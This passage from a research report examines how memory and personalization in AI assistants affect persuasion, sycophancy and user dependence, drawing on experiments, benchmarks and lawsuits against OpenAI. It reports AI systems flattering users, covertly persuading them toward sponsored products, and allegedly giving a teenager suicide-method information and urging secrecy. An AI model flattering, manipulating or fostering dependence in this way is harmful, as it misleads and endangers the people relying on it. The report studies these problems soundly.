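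In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots discussed elections with voters. In the first three, the chatbots tailored their answers to political preferences the participants had provided, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received no personalized answers, and found no significant difference in persuasion between that group and participants who received them. Personalization can appear in successful conversations without causing their success, perhaps because people who are open to persuasion tell the chatbot more about themselves.

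Combining past studies does not yet provide much evidence on whether personalization makes an assistant more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans across seven studies. Only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalization, and it came from the GPT-4 debates.

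The quality of the generic argument may matter too. In the debates, the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which point to make, and information about the opponent could have helped. A model that can supply two dozen facts over nine minutes has less need to choose, because it can cover several points and see which ones the person responds to. This would explain why personal data added so little to the longer conversations, but nobody has tested it by varying both argument length and personal data in the same experiment.

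Studies also differ in the type of data they use and the topics they cover, but neither difference neatly explains the results. Matching messages to personality seems more promising than matching them to demographics, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small effect even when they gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal data had a clear advantage over humans except on topics where opinions were strong. This suggests tailoring should work best on people who have no opinion, but in the flood-barrier experiment such people responded less to the tailored arguments.

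None of these experiments used months of real memory. The models received a few demographic facts, a questionnaire answer, a hobby or some headset measurements, not a record of the pharmacist's quarrels, plans and changes of mind. The participants also had not spent months coming to trust the models. The small effect in the *Science* paper is therefore good evidence about short profiles in conversations with strangers, but much weaker evidence about an assistant someone has used every day for a year. Such an assistant might also influence people by agreeing with them, whereas the models in these experiments mostly argued for a position the researchers had assigned.

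To test real memory, researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant with memory for at least six months, have it argue for an assigned position, and randomly turn memory on or off. The number of people they need in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, is roughly

16 × (standard deviation / size of the effect)²

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 1,100 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.43 points would take about 54,000. Asking for people's opinions beforehand would reduce both numbers. A trial of manageable size could therefore show whether real memory is much more persuasive than a short profile, even if it could not measure a very small effect.

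### Biased search results

Experiments on search engines have mostly tested a bias that is the same for every user. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. They gave undecided voters search results that ranked pages favouring one candidate higher. According to Longterm Wiki, the rankings shifted these voters' preferences by 20 percent or more in the United States and India, and one experiment involved real voters during India's 2014 election. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

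AIBRT's *internet studies*, a page from the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, where Epstein works, reports that the shift can reach 80 percent in some demographic groups and that several replications have fully or partly confirmed the effect. In 2022 Epstein and colleagues extended the idea to direct answers, such as those in a box above search results or from a voice assistant, and called this the answer bot effect. The institute concludes that answer boxes also influence opinions, purchases and votes without people's knowledge.

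These percentages are not comparable with the 8.5 points in the *Science* paper. A voter who is almost undecided may switch candidates after a very small change in opinion, so a slight shift on a 100-point scale can change many votes. The experiments show that a search engine could influence people without knowing anything about them, by favouring the same side for everyone. An assistant with a uniform bias could do the same, and turning off its memory would not prevent this.

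Epstein has also studied personalization itself. Epstein (2023) included a paper on the "digital personalization effect" in testimony to the United States Senate. The paper's title stated that personalization "can dramatically increase" the impact of biased content. The version published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2025 has a more cautious title, which refers to "the possible extent" of the increase.

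This work bears directly on whether personal data makes search riskier, but several problems limit how heavily it can be relied on. The experiment estimates how much personalization could add to a deliberate bias, but it does not show that any search engine combines the two. Most audits of Google have found that location affects results more than anything recorded about a person's interests. AIBRT mentions replications of the ranking experiments but none of this one. It also calls the search engine "the most powerful mind control machine ever invented", which goes far beyond what experiments on undecided voters can show. An independent group would need to repeat the experiment, preferably showing the same biased content in a search engine and in a chat assistant, each with and without personal data.

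### Search and chat in the same experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared search with chat directly but did not vary personal data. In the experiment, 2,012 Americans who read e-books chose a book from a large catalogue, some using a search page and others talking to one of five recent models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing by chance would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

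The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book. It also gives a detection score, based on how many of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
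| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Search and chat showed no statistically significant difference when both only listed the sponsored books first. Telling the chat model to persuade people added another 34 points. The danger of chat in this experiment came from its operator's instructions, and a search page has no comparable way to argue for one book over the others. Warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. But the stakes were low, and people might be harder to persuade about an expensive purchase or a change of job.

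The models personalized their pitches without being told to. They tailored descriptions to the user 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Users were an estimated 11.8 points more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this personalization. Two ways of making the other books less appealing had stronger associations with that choice: adding caveats about them (20.9 points) and describing them flatly (18.9 points).

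These figures have the same weakness as the early results from the election chatbots, because the models chose their own strategies. Readers who described their tastes in detail may have been both easier to personalize for and more willing to accept a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues expect a real advertiser could do even better by matching sponsored products to each customer. That is plausible for books, since a good match gives people a real reason to choose one. A good match could also make the sale less harmful, because the reader would be more likely to enjoy the book.

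## Whether memory makes an assistant more agreeable

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and it is common even without memory. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. The study did not test memory, but other researchers have tested whether it makes sycophancy worse.

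### How a remembered belief affects a later answer

Suppose that in March the pharmacist tells an assistant, "Maybe I'm being paranoid, but I think my manager wants me out." The assistant replies that the hospital is short of night staff, which could explain the bad shifts, and the pharmacist closes the app without answering. The memory software then saves a short note, such as "User's manager wants them out", which leaves out the pharmacist's doubt and the assistant's explanation.

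In November the pharmacist asks how to prepare for a meeting with the manager about working hours. The software retrieves the note because it mentions the manager, and adds it to the context. The note doesn't indicate that it records a guess made after a bad shift, so the model may treat it as fact and advise the pharmacist to collect evidence and call a union. The model may also treat the note as a sign of what the pharmacist wants to hear, and take their side for that reason. Either way, the assistant presents the pharmacist's own suspicion as if it were an independent conclusion.

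*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user mentions learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and the model later gives that answer to a neutral question. Ordinary sycophancy usually depends on an opinion in the current conversation, so people can avoid some of it by asking neutrally. Neutral wording helps less when the software adds the opinion from memory, and one saved remark can affect answers for months.

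Accurate memories can mislead too. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who is a cardiologist. Remembering this is a good reason to explain a new guideline in technical terms, but not to recommend the user's preferred treatment when the evidence about the patient favours another. In a preliminary test, adding only accurate and relevant memories reduced the share of correct answers from 96.0 to 77.3 percent. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages would fit a test of as few as 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

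### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how real people's conversations affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a study chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini the questions they would normally ask an assistant, an average of 90 each. The researchers then used these conversations to measure two kinds of sycophancy separately: agreeing too readily with what a person has done, and mirroring the person's political viewpoint.

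To measure agreement, they took ten dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, again choosing ones where the forum had blamed the poster. They rewrote each dilemma so that any of the students might have asked it. Five models answered each one with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile, which was a model's summary of that history. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

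| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 pp | +45 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 pp | +33 pp |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 pp | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 pp | +16 pp |

A memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy rate from 30 percent to about 75 percent, so most of its sycophancy appeared only with personal data. GPT 4.1 Mini, by contrast, failed to suggest any fault in 73 percent of its answers before it had any information about the students. A single figure for what memory adds would not show this difference between models.

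Unlike the raw conversations, the profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. They could have tested this by giving the models the same instruction with an empty profile or another student's profile. Commercial assistants may combine stored data with similar instructions, so the combined effect still matters to their users, though the companies' methods may differ from the simple one in this study.

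Some of the increase in agreement had nothing to do with the students. When the researchers filled the context with ChatGPT-generated conversations from a public collection, covering factual questions and writing tasks but containing no details about any user, agreement rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Subtracting these figures from the effect of the students' own conversations leaves 3 points for Gemini, 10 for Llama and nothing for GPT 4.1 Mini. The Llama figures are the least reliable because the model often answered with gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 55 percent of the generated contexts and 38 percent of the real ones.

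By contrast, adding a student's conversations made no significant difference, on average, to how closely the models mirrored the student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the American government could adopt on topics such as abortion, taxes and immigration, once with the student's conversations and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their politics on a scale from 1 to 4.

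The researchers also had the models guess each student's politics and asked the students to rate how accurate the guesses were. Mirroring rose with rated accuracy, and was about a quarter to half a point higher when the student called the guess very accurate than when the model had declined to guess. An assistant may therefore need to learn something about a person's politics before it can mirror them, but it can become more agreeable without learning anything relevant. Mirroring is also harder to call a fault than agreeableness, since some people want explanations that start from their own values.

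Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personal data can make advice less accommodating. They gave nine models invented profiles describing a person's age, work, education and personality. A judge model compared each personalized answer with a generic answer to the same question, so 50 percent would mean the profile made no difference. On questions about personal problems, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 66 percent of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 percent. On the Reddit dilemmas, profiles had no consistent effect on whom the models blamed.

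In debates, however, when a user disagreed with a model's argument, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position than the unpersonalized one in 73 percent of pairs. In longer debates, having a profile made the one model tested abandon its position more often only when the opponent also included personal experiences in the arguments.

Differences in method may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the Reddit dilemmas. Jain's memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, whereas Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the profiles. The invented profiles also described traits, not months of complaints about a manager. The warmer tone could matter even where the advice is sound because, as Kelley and Riedl point out, people may mistake sympathy and cautious wording for agreement.

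### Tests built around mistaken beliefs

Three tests from 2026 measure what happens when an assistant has stored a belief that should not affect the answer. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built one of these tests, MIST, from 598 existing questions about science, medicine and moral choices. For each question, a model wrote a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which a user expressed that misconception to an assistant.

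The researchers passed these conversations through Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three memory services that developers can add to their own products. They then asked the original question, with the extracted memories in the context. They measured

sycophancy rate = answers that switch to the user's wrong option / answers that were right without any context

If a model gets 190 questions right without context and memory switches 76 of those answers to the user's wrong option, the rate is 40 percent. The table shows the rates for GPT-5.2.

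| What the model received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The result in the first row is noise. Memory made all five models in the test more sycophantic. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6 percent with the full conversation to 40.2 percent with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's reached 69.8 percent. The effect on science was much smaller, perhaps because a model can check a scientific claim against what it learned in training, but may treat a stored moral view as a preference to respect.

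Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to extracting memories from the conversation. With the same minimal instructions, the rate on moral questions was 12.6 percent when the model received the full conversation and 27.7 percent when it received the extracted memories. Presentation also mattered, since labelling the full conversation as memories raised the rate from 12.6 to 21.4 percent.

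They also varied how the simulated assistant had responded to the misconception. When it criticized the belief instead of supporting it, Zep's rate on moral questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent, but Mem0's fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent. Mem0 seems to have recorded the user's claim and dropped the correction, as in the pharmacist's case. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent, so the pharmacist would have been better protected by replying that the assistant was probably right.

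Xiang and colleagues found that extraction can't be the whole explanation. In one part of MemSyco-Bench, they asked factual questions after conversations in which the user had hinted at a wrong answer. The small model Qwen3-8B gave that wrong answer 27 percent of the time without memory and 44 to 65 percent of the time with seven different memory systems. But giving the model the full conversation also raised the rate to 45 percent, about the same as the lowest rate with a memory system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the same pattern at lower rates.

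In tests with Qwen3-8B, about 61 percent of the errors with three of the systems came after the software had retrieved the right information. The model had particular trouble with outdated preferences. One system, A-Mem, supplied both the old and new preferences in 99 percent of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24 percent of them. Similarly, the assistant might still use an older note about the pharmacist's manager even if a newer one said the manager had left in the summer.

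*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models a list of about ten memories and a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97 percent of the 200 sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59 percent, and three models failed on every question. Failures fell substantially when they removed the memories.

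### How much these tests say about ordinary use

The 97 percent figure does not mean that memory spoils nearly every answer. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program that kept rewriting the memories and questions and favoured the combinations most likely to make models fail. They also let each model answer three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was bad. If a model has the same chance p of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

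1 − (1 − p)³

A model that failed on half of its attempts would score 87.5 percent, and one that failed on 69 percent would score 97 percent. These questions are useful for comparing models and testing remedies, but they don't measure how often users get a sycophantic answer.

MIST has a similar limit, because every conversation in it contains a misconception that bears directly on the later question. Nobody has measured how often an assistant retrieves such a belief, but suppose it does so for one question in 100. GPT-5.2's rate of bad answers on moral questions was about 35 percentage points higher with Mem0 than with the full conversation, so memory would add about 3.5 bad answers per 1,000 questions. The true retrieval rate may be low for most people, since about two-thirds of the ChatGPT memories in Garimella's collection were mundane, but much higher for someone who returns to the same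 grievance every week.

The conversations were also artificial. Most human raters found them at least partly realistic, but few of the science conversations seemed very realistic on the stricter test. The tests used memory services and research systems, not the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI.

Jain's study is closer to ordinary use because it started with real conversations. The dilemmas had no planned connection to anything the students had said, and no one had planted a false belief, but two of the models still became at least 33 points more likely to find no fault with the user. This is worrying because, if it also happens in commercial products, sycophancy could affect far more answers than the few for which a mistaken memory is relevant. However, the study had only ten dilemmas and 38 students, all its models date from 2025, and the newest showed no significant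 effect.

### Remedies and what they cost

Turning memory off prevents this kind of sycophancy but also removes its benefits. Bensal and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of memory by changing Mem0, which had the highest rates of sycophancy in their tests. They also checked how well each version answered questions about long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral choices | Correct answers about past conversations |
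|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| A warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extracting the assistant's replies as well as the user's | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| A prose summary of both sides instead of separate notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, although the rate was still about twice as high as with the full conversation. They were about as short as ordinary memories, so their advantage did not come from storing more text. The tested version could not update old summaries, so it would probably get worse as contradictory information built up. When the software extracted the assistant's replies, it often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's own belief.

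Warnings can make a model too cautious about using memory. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it often did better when a memory conflicted with evidence, but its accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on questions that called for personalization. Asking "Are you sure?", as a user who suspects flattery might well do, lowered average accuracy with every memory system they tried.

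Filtering memories has a similar drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model only the memories most similar to the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having another model choose the memories barely reduced sycophancy. The remedy that best balanced the two kinds of failure was a set of instructions to judge each memory's relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts. The instructions were refined automatically using examples of failure.

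*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective filter on four small open models. A separate model decided whether to keep, rewrite or drop each memory, depending on what the question needed. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on MemSyco-Bench was 44 percent with the filter and 14 percent with no memories, partly because many of the questions can't be answered without them. The filter reduced sycophancy on factual questions for all four models.

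The method had no clear advantage over a simpler one that kept every memory but labeled it, for example as the user's belief rather than an established fact. This label would restore some of the doubt that extraction removed from the pharmacist's note. Neither method solved the harder cases, where a memory conflicted with evidence. Three of the four models still followed the memory in at least 80 percent of those cases.

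### Agreement from a search engine

A search engine can also confirm a belief. A leading query such as "signs your manager wants you out" will probably return pages that list such signs, and a forum thread may show strangers siding with someone in a similar position. But the people who wrote these pages know nothing about the pharmacist or the manager, so the pharmacist still has to decide whether the description fits. An assistant can endorse the pharmacist's own account of events by writing that the manager has been unfair to the pharmacist since March.

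A search history can change only which pages appear and in what order, and in the 2020 audit of Google, months of partisan browsing did not make the results match a user's politics. Memory therefore probably adds more sycophancy in chat than a search history adds in search, but nobody has tested this by putting the same personal conflicts to both systems, with and without stored data. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which people searched more selectively for political information when they used language models, but that finding is about the chat format, not memory.

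### Why users may not object

People tend to like sycophantic answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who used the affirming model became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were about 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Across all three experiments, which had 2,405 participants, people rated the affirming answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality.

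People also had trouble recognizing the flattery. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective. The models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to justify the users' behaviour in neutral, academic language. The experiments had no neutral version, so participants may have preferred the sycophantic one partly because they disliked being criticized. Even so, a company that adjusts its assistant based on users' ratings has a reason to leave the sycophancy in.

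Memory could let an assistant learn which users like agreement most. Kelley and Riedl saw a sign of this in their debates, where models gave more accommodating replies to users whose profiles suggested, without stating, that they wanted validation. Nobody had told the models to look for this.

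## What using a personalized assistant over time does to people

Most experiments on persuasion and sycophancy end after a conversation or two, but memory is meant for people who come back. In two large randomized trials, people talked to an assistant for days or weeks, some with memory and some without, and memory changed little for the average participant. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame on ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs in at least one case name memory as part of the cause. Even the two large trials were far too small to detect such rare harm, so they can't show whether that claim is true.

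### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind trial, published in September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues compared a plain model with two personalized versions, one with a memory of earlier sessions and one with a profile from an intake survey. Each of the 992 participants talked to one version for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on topics such as what makes a relationship healthy and how to set boundaries with someone who drains your energy. Participants rated both personalized versions as much more personal than the plain one.

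The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance and corrected those results for the number of tests. They did not correct their exploratory tests, so some of those results may be due to chance. The table shows the difference between each personalized version and the plain one as an effect size, d. To get d, the difference is divided by the residual standard deviation, which measures the variation in scores that the statistical model does not explain. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

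| Outcome | Memory | Intake survey | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI, averaged over the sessions | 0.03 | 0.08 | Planned |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 | Planned |
| Overall disclosure, as participants reported it | 0.00 | −0.05 | Planned |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 | Exploratory |
| Willingness to take the AI's advice after the first session | −0.35* | −0.41* | Exploratory |
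| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* | Exploratory |

Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session with all three versions, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The average scores were 4.16 without personal data, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of memory, calculated from the published statistics, is about −0.23 to 0.28 points. Memory may therefore have made people feel somewhat closer to the model, but the effect was probably less than half that of four more days of use.

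The researchers tested whether people relied too much on the AI by asking them, at the end of the study, to list unusual uses for a paperclip, with a bonus promised for plausible ones. An AI window offered 20 suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. People who had used the memory version accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did, but they accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more from the ten plausible ones. This could mean that memory made them more open to the AI's ideas without making them less critical. The task is a rough test. One of the "impossible" uses was replacing a compass needle, which a magnetized steel paperclip can do, and judging uses for a paperclip is very different from judging advice about a failing marriage.

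Participants whose assistant had memory didn't report sharing more about themselves, but they may have shared more. The researchers had a model count the separate feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in people's messages. The count grew by 0.16 per session when the assistant had no personal data and by 0.25 when it had memory (d = 0.08 for the difference). This result was also exploratory, and the difference in the average count, 3.34 against 3.04, narrowly missed significance. If the effect is real, memory leads people to give the assistant more of the personal information that memory depends on.

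The lower initial willingness to take advice is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. But on the first day the memory version had no memories and differed from the plain version only in its instructions on how to personalize, so those instructions must explain any real effect in that group. Over the next four days people became more willing to take advice from every version, and the survey group made up much of the difference.

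Only one planned comparison found a significant difference between the groups, and it favoured personalization. By the end, people in the plain and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice than they had at the start. People in the survey group did not, and they were more comfortable asking an expert than the plain group was (d = 0.29). The researchers had changed their planned analysis for this outcome. They speculate that a model that brings up earlier conversations feels like a friend, so people may see it less as a machine than they would a model working from a questionnaire. Everyone used an AI, so the trial can't show whether AI use caused the decline in the plain and memory groups.

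The researchers planned for about 380 people in each group to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30. They could easily have missed smaller effects. They also told the personalized models not to speculate beyond what people had said, whereas up to 23 percent of the ChatGPT memories in Dash and colleagues' collection went beyond it. The trial is good evidence that a cautious form of memory has no large effect on most people within a week.

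### Four weeks of daily conversation

An earlier trial lasted longer and tested memory separately from friendliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal calculations, to set how relationship-seeking its replies were. The warmest replies included jokes, expressions of feeling and claims of personal experience, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without access to their previous chats.

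Participants rated how well the model remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it, but memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. The table compares the effect of memory with the effect of a warm rather than a cold personality, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Memory | Warm personality |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | No detectable effect | +7.4 |
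| How much it seemed like a friend and not a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seemed | +4.5 | +11.0 |

Neither memory nor warmth had a detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, which the researchers measured with standard questions on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. But memory made the model seem more like a friend, which fits the argument that continuity helps people feel they have a relationship with an assistant. Warmth also made the model seem more like a friend, and its effect was about five times as large.

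Warmth also made the model seem more personalized than it was. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalized than those with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues think this illusion may explain why real memory added so little. The illusion is also a reason to distrust surveys in which users blame or praise an assistant's memory, since some users may be reacting to its manner.

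The trial found early signs of dependence, though these were linked to warmth and emotional conversation. About 23 percent of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less. The researchers calculated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of political topics with a cold one. The pattern is much milder than addiction, but it was common enough for a trial of this size to detect.

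Dependence also varies between people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who already trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it became more dependent. The same paper describes research showing that distressed, isolated users of the companion chatbot Replika could become attached to it when it gave them emotional support. An average across the general population is a poor measure of the effect on such users.

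### What the lawsuits allege about memory

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

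The complaint makes two allegations about memory. The first is that memory helped make him dependent. OpenAI had turned it on by default, he left it on, and ChatGPT allegedly built a detailed psychological profile that it used to hold his attention and to seem to understand him better than any person could. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability also encouraged dependence.

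The second allegation is that ChatGPT had the information it needed to protect him and did not use it. Its memory had recorded his age and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for possible self-harm. Edelson PC argues that any reasonable system would have recognized an emergency from this history, but that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to assume good intentions each time he returned. If so, part of the failure was that ChatGPT used too little personal context.

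Even if every allegation is true, it is hard to tell how much memory contributed. For almost the whole period, ChatGPT could draw on saved memories but not on past chats in general. Several of the alleged failures also took place within a single conversation. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, a weakness of chat that would remain with memory off. It also cites OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o, the model Raine used, handled requests about self-harm correctly every time in single-question tests, but only 73.5 percent of the time in longer exchanges.

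OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a court filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also wrote that he had told ChatGPT he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among the lawsuits. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed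 suicidal thoughts and contributed to people's psychological decline.

In June, Tech Justice Law filed *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) on behalf of a mother whose daughter had died by suicide. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly designed ChatGPT to keep the daughter engaged at the expense of her safety. Florida sued the company the same month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits from eight more states on October 14 and four new private suits expected to join the coordinated cases. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. They also claim that ChatGPT makes users dependent through sycophancy and imitation of human emotion. The coordinated cases were still pending in mid-October, so these claims remain allegations.

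Lawsuits can reveal harm that no research trial would find, because they start with the people who were hurt. But they don't show how common that harm is, and they leave out people whom an assistant talked out of suicide, because those people have no reason to sue.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users active in a given week who show each of three warning signs.

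| Sign in the person's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the figures can't be added together. They also count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have had the same thoughts without using it, and some may have gone to it for help. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve.

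The company also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the subject. It credits new training to recognize distress and changes such as moving sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If the improvement is even roughly that large, a company can remove much of the danger by changing how a model responds to distress, without turning memory off.

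The figures don't separate people with memory on from people with it off. OpenAI could make that comparison, and it has better data than any outside researcher.

### Why a trial of 1,000 people misses rare harm

Suppose memory causes a severe harm, such as a suicide attempt, in one user in 10,000 over the length of a trial. If 1,000 people used an assistant with memory, the researchers would expect 0.1 cases. The chance of seeing none at all would be

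(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The trial would therefore have no cases about nine times out of ten, even though the harm was real. The DeepMind trial had 992 participants, but only about a third of them used the memory version, so its chance of having no cases rises to about 97 percent.

Finding no cases of harm sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. When none of n people are harmed, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3/n. For 1,000 people, that is about 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the rate assumed here.

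Finding a single case would not settle the matter either, because people also come to harm without memory. Researchers would have to show that it happens more often with memory. If p₁ is the rate without memory and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is about

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

If memory doubled the rate of harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase. Yet in a product with 100 million users, the same increase would harm 10,000 more people.

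A trial that recruited only people at high risk could be much smaller, needing about 2,400 people in each group to detect an increase from 1 to 2 percent. But it would be hard to justify giving people at risk of suicide a product that the researchers suspected of making them worse. Researchers also have to protect the people they do recruit. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout, and Akbulut and colleagues toned down their model after the pilot. These precautions may have made the trials safer than the products people use at home. The trials were also short, at four weeks or less, whereas Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months.

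A company can study rare harm without a new trial. ChatGPT's paying users got memory of past chats before its free users did, so OpenAI could check whether warning signs became more common in each group when it got memory. But memory may also lead people to confide more, and there is some hint of this in the DeepMind trial. An increase in messages about suicide could therefore mean that users were telling ChatGPT more about distress they already felt.

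### When personal context protects

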